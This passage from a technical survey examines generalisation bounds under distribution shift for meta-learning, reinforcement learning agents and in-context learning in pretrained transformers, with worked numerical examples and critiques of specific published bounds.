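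Smaller changes are much harder to detect. With ten trials the margin is 0.40, so the method reports a shift only if the arm fails more than half the time. A failure rate of 30% would usually go undetected, although it is three times the certified limit. The method can also report that performance is no worse than on the source, and it returns "unknown" when the trials support neither conclusion.

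### Agents that act over many steps

Many agents learn by trial and error, so their data no longer consist of one independent observation per course. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three difficulties for PAC-Bayesian bounds in this setting: observations within a run are correlated, the agent's policy affects which states it sees, and estimates of its total reward can vary widely. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, add that a robot's data also depend on its physical constraints, and that collecting more data does not by itself remove the correlations.

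Liu treats each whole decision problem as one observation. A task is a Markov decision process, which specifies how the starting state is drawn, how each action changes the state, and what reward follows. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so an agent's return, its total discounted reward, is at most 1/(1−γ). The meta-learner sets u from n training tasks, and the agent then adapts to task Tᵢ with a policy φᵢ. The average amount by which the training return exceeds the target return is at most

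[ √(2·KL(P‖Q)) + √(2·I(u; T₁,…,Tₙ)/n) + √(2·Σᵢ I(φᵢ; Tᵢ | u)/n) ] / (1−γ).

The first term is the shift, and it does not depend on n. As a fraction of the highest possible return, it equals √(2·KL(P‖Q)), so the bound is vacuous once the divergence reaches 0.5. A tighter constant for bounded returns would halve this term and raise that threshold to 2. The second term falls as the number of training tasks grows.

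The third term measures how much information each adapted policy carries about its own task, and it need not shrink with more tasks. Liu concludes that meta-reinforcement learning has a residual bias even without a shift. But the term seems to come from the proof, which compares policies adapted to their tasks with policies chosen independently of them. Suppose P and Q are the same and contain two equally likely tasks that require different policies. If the agent adapts correctly, the third term is √(2 log 2) ≈ 1.18 times the highest possible return. The bound is therefore vacuous, although the true gap goes to zero as long as u depends little on any one task.

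Liu also analyses a learner that adds random noise to each update of u and of the policies. The noise limits the information terms but leaves the shift term unchanged.

### Splitting the shift into starts, dynamics and rewards

A change in the floor surface affects a robot differently from a change in its starting position. Liu splits the divergence accordingly, for runs with steps numbered 0 to H:

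KL(P‖Q) ≤ KL(starting states) + (H+1) · max[ KL(next state) + KL(reward) ].

The maximum is over all states and actions, and each divergence compares the source with the target. A change in the starting states counts once, while a change in the dynamics or rewards counts at every step.

The proof compares one source process with one target process, so it does not cover two distributions over many tasks. It also bounds the divergence between the processes' runs, which can be much smaller than the divergence between task distributions. Suppose a robot's wheels slip with probability 0.05 per step in a simulator and 0.06 in reality. These are different tasks, so KL(P‖Q) is infinite, but the divergence between 100-step runs is at most 100 × 0.00094 = 0.094.

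The split is still useful for a fixed policy that moves from one process to another. By Pinsker's inequality, the slipping wheels can change the return by at most 22% of its maximum over 100 steps and 68% over 1,000 steps. This bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, even if the extra slipping hardly matters in practice.

Taking the maximum over all states makes this worse. If the wheels slip more only on ramps, where the robot spends 1% of its steps, the bound still counts the change at every step. An earlier line of Liu's proof averages over the states the robot visits. Using that line instead reduces the limit for 1,000 steps from 68% to 7%.

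### Does the shift shrink with more data per task?

Liu's Theorem 1 concerns ordinary meta-learning, with m readings from each of n users. Let W stand for the n fitted models. The average amount by which the training loss exceeds the target loss is supposed to be at most

√( 2σ² · [ I(u, W; Z₁,…,Zₙ) + n·KL(P_Z‖Q_Z) ] / (nm) ).

This bound resembles the average-case bound of Jose and colleagues, except that it also divides the divergence by m. If the bound were right, developers could often remove the effect of a shift in users by collecting more readings from each user.

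The two-task example shows that it is wrong. Kind A makes up 80% of source users and 50% of target users. Suppose the application uses the same model whatever the data, and that model's loss is 1 on every reading from kind A and 0 on every reading from kind B. The average loss is 0.8 in training and 0.5 at deployment, so the gap is 0.3 for every m.

The learner ignores the data, so the mutual information is zero. KL(P_Z‖Q_Z) is at most KL(P‖Q), which is 0.193 here. With σ² = 1/4, the theorem bounds the gap by √(0.193/(2m)).

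| Readings per user | True gap | Liu's limit is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The bound fails when there are two or more readings per user. The proof treats the average of all nm losses as σ/√(nm)-sub-Gaussian, which would hold if all nm readings were independent. But readings from the same user are independent only conditional on the user's identity. In this example, a user's first reading determines the loss on all the others, so m readings from a user provide no more averaging than one.

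Using σ/√n instead removes the division by m and gives a limit of 0.31 for every m, as in the average-case bound. The original formula is safe when each population contains a single task, because the readings are then independent and the divergence between data sets grows in proportion to m, which cancels the division. The error does not affect the reinforcement-learning bound above, which does not divide by m. Liu's version for agents that learn from recorded data does divide by m and has the same problem.

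### Broad training and narrow deployment

Developers often train an agent on a wide range of tasks and deploy it on only some of them, which makes KL(P‖Q) infinite. Liu gives a separate bound for this case that contains no divergence between P and Q.

The proof imagines n pairs of tasks. A fair coin Uᵢ decides which task of pair i goes into training, and the other is held back. Let fᵢ be the difference between the agent's returns on the two tasks after it adapts to each, counting a return as zero if the task is not the target task. If n_T is the number of training tasks that match the target task, the gap is at most the average of

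(1/n_T) · Σᵢ √(2·I(fᵢ; Uᵢ | all pairs)) / (1−γ).

The mutual information measures how well someone could guess from the returns which task was used in training. It is zero if the agent does equally well on training tasks and new ones, and it is at most log 2.

Adding unrelated training tasks can affect the bound only by changing what the meta-learner learns, because a pair without the target task has fᵢ = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Liu warns that such tasks may make the bound worse because n grows while n_T stays fixed, but that growth alone does not change the bound.

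This bound compares tasks of the same kind inside and outside the training set, so it tests for memorisation. It shows only that the training return of an agent trained on everything is not inflated on the narrow set of tasks, not that the agent is good at them. Liu's corresponding bound for ordinary meta-learning divides by m again. A meta-learner that recognises its training data sets can violate this bound, because the difference between seen and unseen data sets may stay large for every m.

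### Acting on the wrong prior

An agent can also lose reward because its prior comes from the wrong population. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. The site starts with a prior over visitors' tastes and updates it after each recommendation. If that prior is based on earlier visitors from P and the new visitors come from Q, the site has little time to correct it.

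Their main example is Thompson sampling. At each step, the agent draws one plausible task from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best for it. Let TV be the total variation distance between P and Q, and suppose each action's mean reward lies between 0 and 1. Over H steps on target tasks, an agent that starts from P earns at most

2H² · TV

less than one that starts from Q. The proof first shows that, on average, the two agents' beliefs after the same history differ by at most 2·TV. Their choices at each step therefore differ by at most that much, and over H steps the distributions of their whole runs differ by at most 2H·TV. A run earns at most H, which gives the second factor of H.

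With TV = 0.01, the bound limits the loss over ten steps to 2 out of a possible 10. Over 50 steps it allows a loss of 50 out of 50, so it is vacuous. In the two-task example, where TV is 0.3, it is vacuous for runs of two or more steps. The bound is most informative for short runs, because in a very long run an agent can often learn the task from its own experience, as long as its prior gave that task some probability.

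Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the factor H² is unavoidable in general. They construct two priors for which the loss is close to H²·TV/2, a quarter of the upper bound. This construction applies to long runs with far more actions than steps and a TV much smaller than 1/H. Their results also cover agents that draw k plausible tasks at each step, with an extra factor of k in both bounds.

Whether a source certificate remains valid is a separate question. If the same agent moves from P to Q, its expected total reward falls by at most H·TV, because only the mix of tasks changes. With TV = 0.01 and H = 10 steps, a certified reward of 7 guarantees at least 6.9 on the target. An agent with the right prior might still earn up to 2 more than this agent.

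Liu criticises total variation for treating the task as a whole, so the bound cannot show whether the starting states, the dynamics or the rewards have changed. However, total variation is always finite, whereas Liu's KL divergence can be infinite.

Developers can reduce the loss by estimating the prior from more tasks. For rewards of 0 or 1 and independent beta priors on A actions, Simchowitz and colleagues show that on the order of A²/ε² tasks are enough to reduce TV to ε. To keep the total reward lost below a fixed amount, ε must shrink in proportion to 1/H². By these bounds, an agent that acts for twice as long needs 16 times as many training tasks.

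In a simulation with six actions and ten steps per task, some actions had correlated rewards. An agent that estimated the means and the correlations from 5,000 tasks then did nearly as well as one given the true prior. An agent that estimated only the means levelled off at a much lower reward.

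## Pretrained transformers tested on a different mix of tasks

Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models, and their in-context learning fits the two-level set-up of the health application. Each prompt contains m examples from one task and a new input, the query, whose outcome the network must predict. Pretraining on n tasks from P fixes the network's weights, which act as the setting u. The base learner is the computation the network performs on a prompt. Q is the mix of tasks in the prompts the network receives after release.

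### A shift that multiplies the pretraining error

The bound in Theorem 4.1 of Jose and colleagues has a minimum that more source data cannot lower. In *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) prove a bound in which the shift instead multiplies an error that more pretraining can reduce.

Their bound involves two better predictors. The oracle is given the task a prompt comes from and predicts the true average outcome for the query. The ideal Bayesian predictor g is given only P and the prompt. It weights each task in P by how well that task explains the examples, then averages the tasks' predictions. No other function of the prompt has a lower expected squared error on source tasks.

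Let E be the excess pretraining error, the amount by which the transformer's squared error on new source tasks exceeds that of g. Let G be the mean squared distance between g and the oracle on target tasks. Suppose all true average outcomes lie between −R and R, and the developers clip the transformer's predictions to that range. By Proposition 2.1, the transformer's squared error on target tasks exceeds the oracle's by at most

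4R√((1 + χ²(Q‖P)) · E) + 2G.

The proof splits the distance between the transformer and the oracle into the distance from the transformer to g and the distance from g to the oracle. Because the square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, the second distance gives the term 2G.

For the first distance, let Z(T) be the mean squared distance between the transformer and g on prompts from task T. Since g is the average outcome given the prompt, the average of Z over source tasks is exactly E. Its average over target tasks equals the average of (Q/P)·Z over source tasks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of

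(average of (Q/P)² under P) × (average of Z² under P).

The first factor is 1 + χ²(Q‖P). Both predictors take values between −R and R, so Z is at most 4R² and the second factor is at most 4R²E. The average of Z over target tasks is therefore at most 2R√((1 + χ²)E), and doubling this limit gives the first term of the bound.

The table shows this term for R = 1. The last column uses the earlier shift in which average blood sugar rises by three standard deviations.

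| Excess pretraining error E | No shift | Two-task shift (1 + χ² = 1.56) | Three-deviation shift (1 + χ² = 8,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| 0.000001 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.36 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.036 |

The excess error cannot exceed 4 when R = 1, so the entry of 36 is vacuous. To reduce the term to 0.05, developers need E to be about 0.0001 after the two-task shift but about 0.00000002 after the three-deviation shift.

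The floor is absent because the two results bound different quantities. Theorem 4.1 bounds the difference between source loss and target loss, which can persist even for a perfect learner if the target tasks are noisier. Proposition 2.1 bounds how far the transformer falls short of the best possible prediction on target tasks. That shortfall can vanish on both populations because the transformer can respond differently to each prompt. In the earlier example, a single number u could not suit both kinds of user equally well.

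The square root makes the first term larger than necessary. Without a shift, the average of Z is E, so the term could be 2E. When E = 0.0001, this lowers it from 0.04 to 0.0002. If Q/P never exceeds B, the maximum-ratio inequality replaces the term with 2B·E, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0005 for the two-task shift.

### What the ideal predictor still gets wrong

More pretraining brings the transformer closer to g but does not improve g, which uses the wrong prior when tasks come from Q. In the earlier example of a three-deviation shift, with a training mean of 0, each reading equals the user's long-run average plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. Given m readings, g predicts their sum divided by m + 1, which pulls the estimate towards the training mean. The mean squared distance between this estimate and the user's long-run average is 1/(m+1) for source users and (m+10)/(m+1)²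 for target users.

| Readings in the prompt | Source users | Target users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.165 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0108 |

A predictor with the right prior would achieve the middle column on target users too. The wrong prior makes the error 5.5 times as large with one reading, but only 9% larger with 100. (Proposition 2.1 needs bounded averages, so to apply it here we would have to cut off the tails of both distributions.)

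The examples in the prompt can correct a prior only if the prior gives the true task some probability. If no training user had an average above 1, g would never predict more than 1. For a new user with an average of 3, g's squared error would be at least 4 however many readings the prompt contained. The chi-squared divergence is also infinite here, so both terms of the bound require the target tasks to lie within the support of P, the range of tasks that pretraining can produce.

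Within that support, Ma and colleagues bound g's error separately for every task. Their pretraining mix contains regression functions with several levels of smoothness. For functions of d inputs with smoothness β, g's squared error is at most of order m^(−2β/(2β+d)), so smoother functions are easier to learn. With one input, ten times as many examples reduce this bound by a factor of 6.3 at β = 2 and 7.7 at β = 4. If Q contains tasks of one level and has chi-squared divergence at most κ from the source tasks of that level, a large enough transformer with enough pretraining achieves the same rate. Even a predictor designed with full knowledge of Q cannot achieve a faster rate if Q/P is bounded within that level.

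The theorem does not give the required network size or number of pretraining tasks, both of which grow with κ. It also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest possible training loss. Ma and colleagues expect that fine-tuning may still help if the network is too small, there is too little pretraining data, the shift is large, or some target tasks lie outside the source support.

The experiment tested the theory on a 24-layer transformer modelled on GPT-2 medium, an early language model. Each task was a random function of one linear combination of five inputs, at one of four smoothness levels, and each prompt contained 30 nearly noiseless examples. Pretraining used about 115 million prompts. For the shifted test, some of the functions' coefficients were drawn between 0 and 1 instead of between −1 and 1. Across 100,000 test functions, the error fell as smoothness rose and was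 similar with and without the shift. The logarithm of the error was roughly linear in the exponent from the theory.

Halving the range of one coefficient doubles Q/P on the remaining half, so halving the ranges of ten coefficients would make 1 + χ² equal to 1,024. Ma and colleagues did not calculate the divergence or E for their experiment, so their results support the predicted robustness but do not test the formula. They also measured errors for coefficients between 1 and 2, outside the source support, but drew no conclusion from those errors.

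### A cost proportional to Wasserstein distance

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, find an additional error that pretraining does not remove. They study causal models such as GPT, which predict each item from the items before it, and masked models such as BERT, which fill in a hidden item from the context on both sides. Their bound grows at the same rate for both.

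They take the distance between two tasks to be the Wasserstein distance between the tasks' data distributions. W is the resulting Wasserstein distance between P and Q. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss changes by at most C·W, with

C = L · (K + √2 · max(1, K)).

L limits how fast the loss changes with the outcome and the prediction, and K limits how fast the prediction changes with the examples and the query.

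For a pretrained network, the excess loss on target tasks is at most 2C·W plus terms that shrink with more pretraining tasks, more examples per task and more examples in the prompt. The factor of 2 appears because the proof moves from P to Q twice, once for the trained network and once for the best predictor in its class. If L = K = 1 and tasks move by 0.1 on average, the 2C·W term is 0.48, however much pretraining is done.

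One bound multiplies and the other adds because they rest on different assumptions. Ma and colleagues assume that every target task is possible in pretraining and that the transformer can come arbitrarily close to g. Liu and colleagues assume neither, so their bound covers populations that share no tasks. It also covers networks too limited to suit every task, for which the best weights under P may be poor under Q. However, they require the loss and the predictions to change gradually.

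The added term, 2C·W, can be an artefact of the proof when the assumptions of Ma and colleagues also hold. Suppose every target task is possible in pretraining and the class contains a function that gives the true average outcome for every task. With squared error, that function is best under both P and Q, so the excess loss on the target is zero with unlimited tasks and examples, but the bound still includes this term.

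K may also be very large. Liu and colleagues prove that K is finite for a transformer with bounded inputs and fixed weights, but their upper bound on K multiplies from layer to layer. If each layer could double the distance between two inputs, the bound would be about 1,000 after 10 layers and 17 million after 24. Their experiments compare causal and masked networks on synthetic functions. One adds noise to the outcomes at test time, but none measures W, so the size of the shift term remains untested.

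### Training on part of the task space

Some pretrained networks do better than both bounds guarantee. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on part of a task space and tested them on the rest. Each task was a list of ten weights, treated as a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the outcome was the weighted sum of ten inputs. The training tasks filled a cap around one pole, with a half-angle that ranged from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere) in steps of 15°. The networks had ten layers, and each prompt contained about 50 examples.

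When the cap was narrower than about 120°, the network predicted well inside it and worse outside. For caps of about 120° or wider, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere, even for tasks 175° from the training pole. With outcome noise of variance 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135°.

The ideal Bayesian predictor would fail on those distant tasks because it can never converge to a task outside the cap. After training on a 120° cap, the closest it can get to a task at 175° is 55° away, which gives a squared error of about 0.85. The networks did much better because they had not learned g exactly. Proposition 2.1 does not cover this success, because E measures only how closely the network matches g on source tasks, and two networks with the same E can behave quite differently elsewhere.

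Goddard and colleagues also found that a narrow prior helps when the prompt contains few examples. In that setting, networks trained on caps of up to about 90° beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside the cap. Networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares, which favours no part of the sphere.

No density ratio predicts the threshold. For tasks at 175°, Q/P is infinite whether the training cap is 105° or 120°, but only the network trained on the 120° cap handles them well. If the target is instead the whole sphere, P/Q is finite and KL(P‖Q) is the logarithm of one over the cap's share of the sphere.

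| Dimensions | Cap | Share of the sphere | KL(P‖Q) | Low error everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105° | 78% | 0.25 | no |
| 10 | 120° | 94% | 0.06 | yes |
| 3 | 120° | 75% | 0.29 | yes |

Goddard and colleagues found the threshold near 120° in both three and ten dimensions. The three-dimensional network therefore succeeded at a larger divergence than the one at which the ten-dimensional network failed. P/Q gives the same wrong ordering, so the constant in Kalavasis and colleagues' polynomial inequality would not predict the threshold either. Networks with two, three and ten layers also had the same threshold.

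The threshold depends on the kind of task. It was about 135° for a classification problem. When the tasks were small nonlinear networks, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues chose the weights.

Generalising beyond the cap takes many training tasks as well as a wide cap. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more networks on between 4 and 2,048 distinct tasks. With too few tasks, a network failed even on new tasks inside its own cap. With many tasks but a narrow cap, it succeeded only inside the cap, and with many tasks and a wide cap it succeeded everywhere. A ratio calculated from the two caps would not predict the first failure, because it depends on the distribution the tasks come from and not on how many of them the network was trained on.

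Such networks can still fail under other shifts. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on weight vectors at right angles to all the training vectors. They also cite failures when the input distribution changed. In their own test of input diversity, they restricted the training inputs to a cap and found a less regular transition at about 105°.

### Light and heavy tails in pretraining

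The density ratio does better at comparing pretraining mixes that all give the target tasks some probability. A theorem in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* concerns the tasks that the ideal Bayesian predictor considers likely after m examples. If the true task is θ, the average divergence between those tasks and θ is at most of order

log(1/P(θ)) / m,

plus terms that depend little on P. A task that was ten times rarer in pretraining adds only log 10, or 2.3, to the numerator. If P(θ) is zero, the error no longer vanishes as m grows.

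Averaged over target tasks, log(1/P(θ)) equals KL(Q‖P) plus a quantity that depends only on Q. So for a given target population, ranking pretraining mixes by this bound gives the same order as ranking them by KL(Q‖P). The table compares two source distributions for one coefficient, a normal distribution and a Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. The target is normal with standard deviation 1 and a shifted mean.

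| Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | KL(Q‖P), normal source | KL(Q‖P), heavy-tailed source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5.5 |

By this measure, the normal source is better for small shifts and the heavy-tailed source for large ones. In the study's experiments, six-layer transformers learned linear functions of eight inputs from up to 64 noisy examples, with new pretraining tasks at every step. Here too, light-tailed pretraining gave the lowest error at small shifts and heavy-tailed pretraining the lowest at large ones. Heavy tails also helped eight-layer networks that predicted a random process drifting back towards its mean when the shift was large, and these networks did only slightly worse with heavy tails when there was no shift.

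In the study, changing the variance of a normal source affected only the error on unshifted tasks, although the theorem suggests that widening the source should help with shifted tasks, as heavy tails do. For a shift of three standard deviations, doubling the source's standard deviation reduces KL(Q‖P) from 4.5 to 1.4. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives an upper limit for an ideal predictor, but it suggests that KL(Q‖P) is not a reliable guide to trained networks. Changing the tails within another family, the generalised normal distributions, also had only a modest effect in linear regression.

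The advantage of heavy tails also depends on having many pretraining tasks. With a small fixed set of tasks, it disappeared even at large shifts. A heavy-tailed source spreads its tasks more widely, so a small sample represents it less well. The number of tasks mattered most when each sequence depended strongly on its past. Reducing the tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on unshifted tasks for the process with the strongest dependence, but barely changed it for the process with the weakest.

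### Coverage of responses

A density ratio can also compare the responses a language model gives with those it should give. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use such a ratio in *The Coverage Principle* to explain when best-of-N sampling works. In this method, the model produces N responses to a prompt, and a checker keeps the best one. It suits problems where a correct answer is easy to recognise, such as mathematical ones with a known result.

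Let D(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the pretraining data, and M(y|x) its probability under the trained model. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = Pr[ D(y|x) / M(y|x) ≥ N ],

where x is a random prompt and y a random response from D. It is the share of the data's responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower values are better.

Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, which D always gives and M gives with probability 1/r. The ratio is r, and N attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 1/r)^N. For large N, this is nearly 100% if r is a tenth of N, about 63% if r equals N, and about 10% if r is ten times N. The failure rate is therefore close to the share of prompts whose ratio exceeds N. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the number of samples is of order N, best-of-N falls short of any reference policy by an amount of the same order as the coverage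 profile.

Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining success, equals KL(D‖M) plus a term that does not depend on the model. KL(D‖M) is the average of log(D/M), while the coverage profile is the probability that log(D/M) is at least log N. KL can therefore favour the model with worse coverage. Suppose each prompt has one correct answer, and model A always gives it probability 0.135. Model B is always right on 90% of prompts, but gives the correct answer probability 0.000045 on the rest. B has the lower KL, about 1 compared with 2 for A, but at N = 1,000 its coverage profile is 0.1, which is worse than A's value of 0.

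| | KL(D‖M) | Cov_100 | Success with 1 attempt | Success with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0 | 13.5% | nearly 100% |
| Model B | 1 | 10% | 90% | 90% |

Model B has the lower KL divergence and is much better with a single attempt, but it is worse with 100 attempts because repeated sampling rarely finds answers to which it gives almost no probability. The coverage profile at N = 100 shows which model is better with 100 attempts.

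KL divergence still gives an upper limit on the coverage profile:

Cov_N ≤ KL(D‖M) / log(N/e).

For a divergence of 1, this guarantees a coverage profile of 10% only when N is about 60,000. The divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so the required N can grow exponentially with the response's length. The rule resembles Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule for importance sampling, where the number of samples needed is about the exponential of a KL divergence.

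Chen and colleagues prove that training for next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, without the same dependence on length. The two measures can differ greatly. If one of two responses has probability 0.001 and the training data contain 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that the rare response never appears. A model that matches the observed frequencies then gives it probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001.

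Chen and colleagues tested these ideas by training models on a graph reasoning task. During training, the KL divergence fell steadily, while coverage sometimes got worse. Across saved versions of the model, both measures predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. Choosing a version with a tournament based on estimated coverage gave better best-of-N results than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence. When they made the problems longer, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, but coverage did not change.

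The result also depends on how well the pretraining data cover the task. If correct responses have probability 10% in the data, a policy that gives only those responses makes each at most ten times as likely as it is in the data. By the maximum-ratio inequality, the final failure rate is then at most about ten times the coverage profile at N/10, so a coverage profile of 0.5% would allow a failure rate of about 5%. The same inequality applies if some kinds of prompt become more common after release, because the coverage profile is an average over the training prompts.

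### From small regression models to language models

The regression experiments use small networks by current standards. Based on their widths and depths, the transformer layers have about 300 million weights in Ma and colleagues' study, 2 million in Goddard and colleagues' study, and 70,000 for the linear functions in the study of heavy tails. Size may not be the main obstacle, since Goddard and colleagues found the same threshold at every depth they tried. The researchers also chose P and Q themselves and could generate as many tasks as they wanted, which is a bigger difference from deployed models.

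Nobody has a list of the tasks in a language model's pretraining text or their probabilities, so developers cannot calculate χ²(Q‖P) or confirm that it is finite. They also cannot measure E, because the ideal Bayesian predictor for text is unknown. A low training loss does not determine E, since part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The bounds for in-context regression also assume independent examples of one task followed by a query, and text does not have this structure.

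In a small illustration, Ma and colleagues gave ChatGPT words paired with numbers. Each number was the word's length times the alphabet position of its first letter, plus one. With two examples, ChatGPT replied that many rules would fit, and with four it found the rule. This illustrates that a harder task needs more examples, but it does not test a shift, because nobody knows how common such puzzles were in pretraining.

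The experiments can help developers decide what to test. They suggest that a language model can cope when the frequency of familiar tasks changes, especially if its prompts contain many examples. They give less reason to rely on it for tasks that pretraining never covered, because similar networks succeeded on some kinds of new task and failed on others. A developer could check this by grouping evaluation tasks by likely familiarity and measuring the error in each group as the number of examples in the prompt increases. If the error on an unfamiliar group levels off well above the error on familiar tasks, more examples are unlikely to close the gap.

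The coverage results are closer to how language models work, because they concern whole responses produced one token at a time. They still assume that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly, and the evidence comes from a synthetic task. Coverage is usually impossible to measure directly because D is unknown for ordinary text. It can be measured in distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, if the stronger model's probabilities are available. Developers can then sample the stronger model's responses, calculate D/M for each, and count how often the ratio exceeds the number of attempts they can make.
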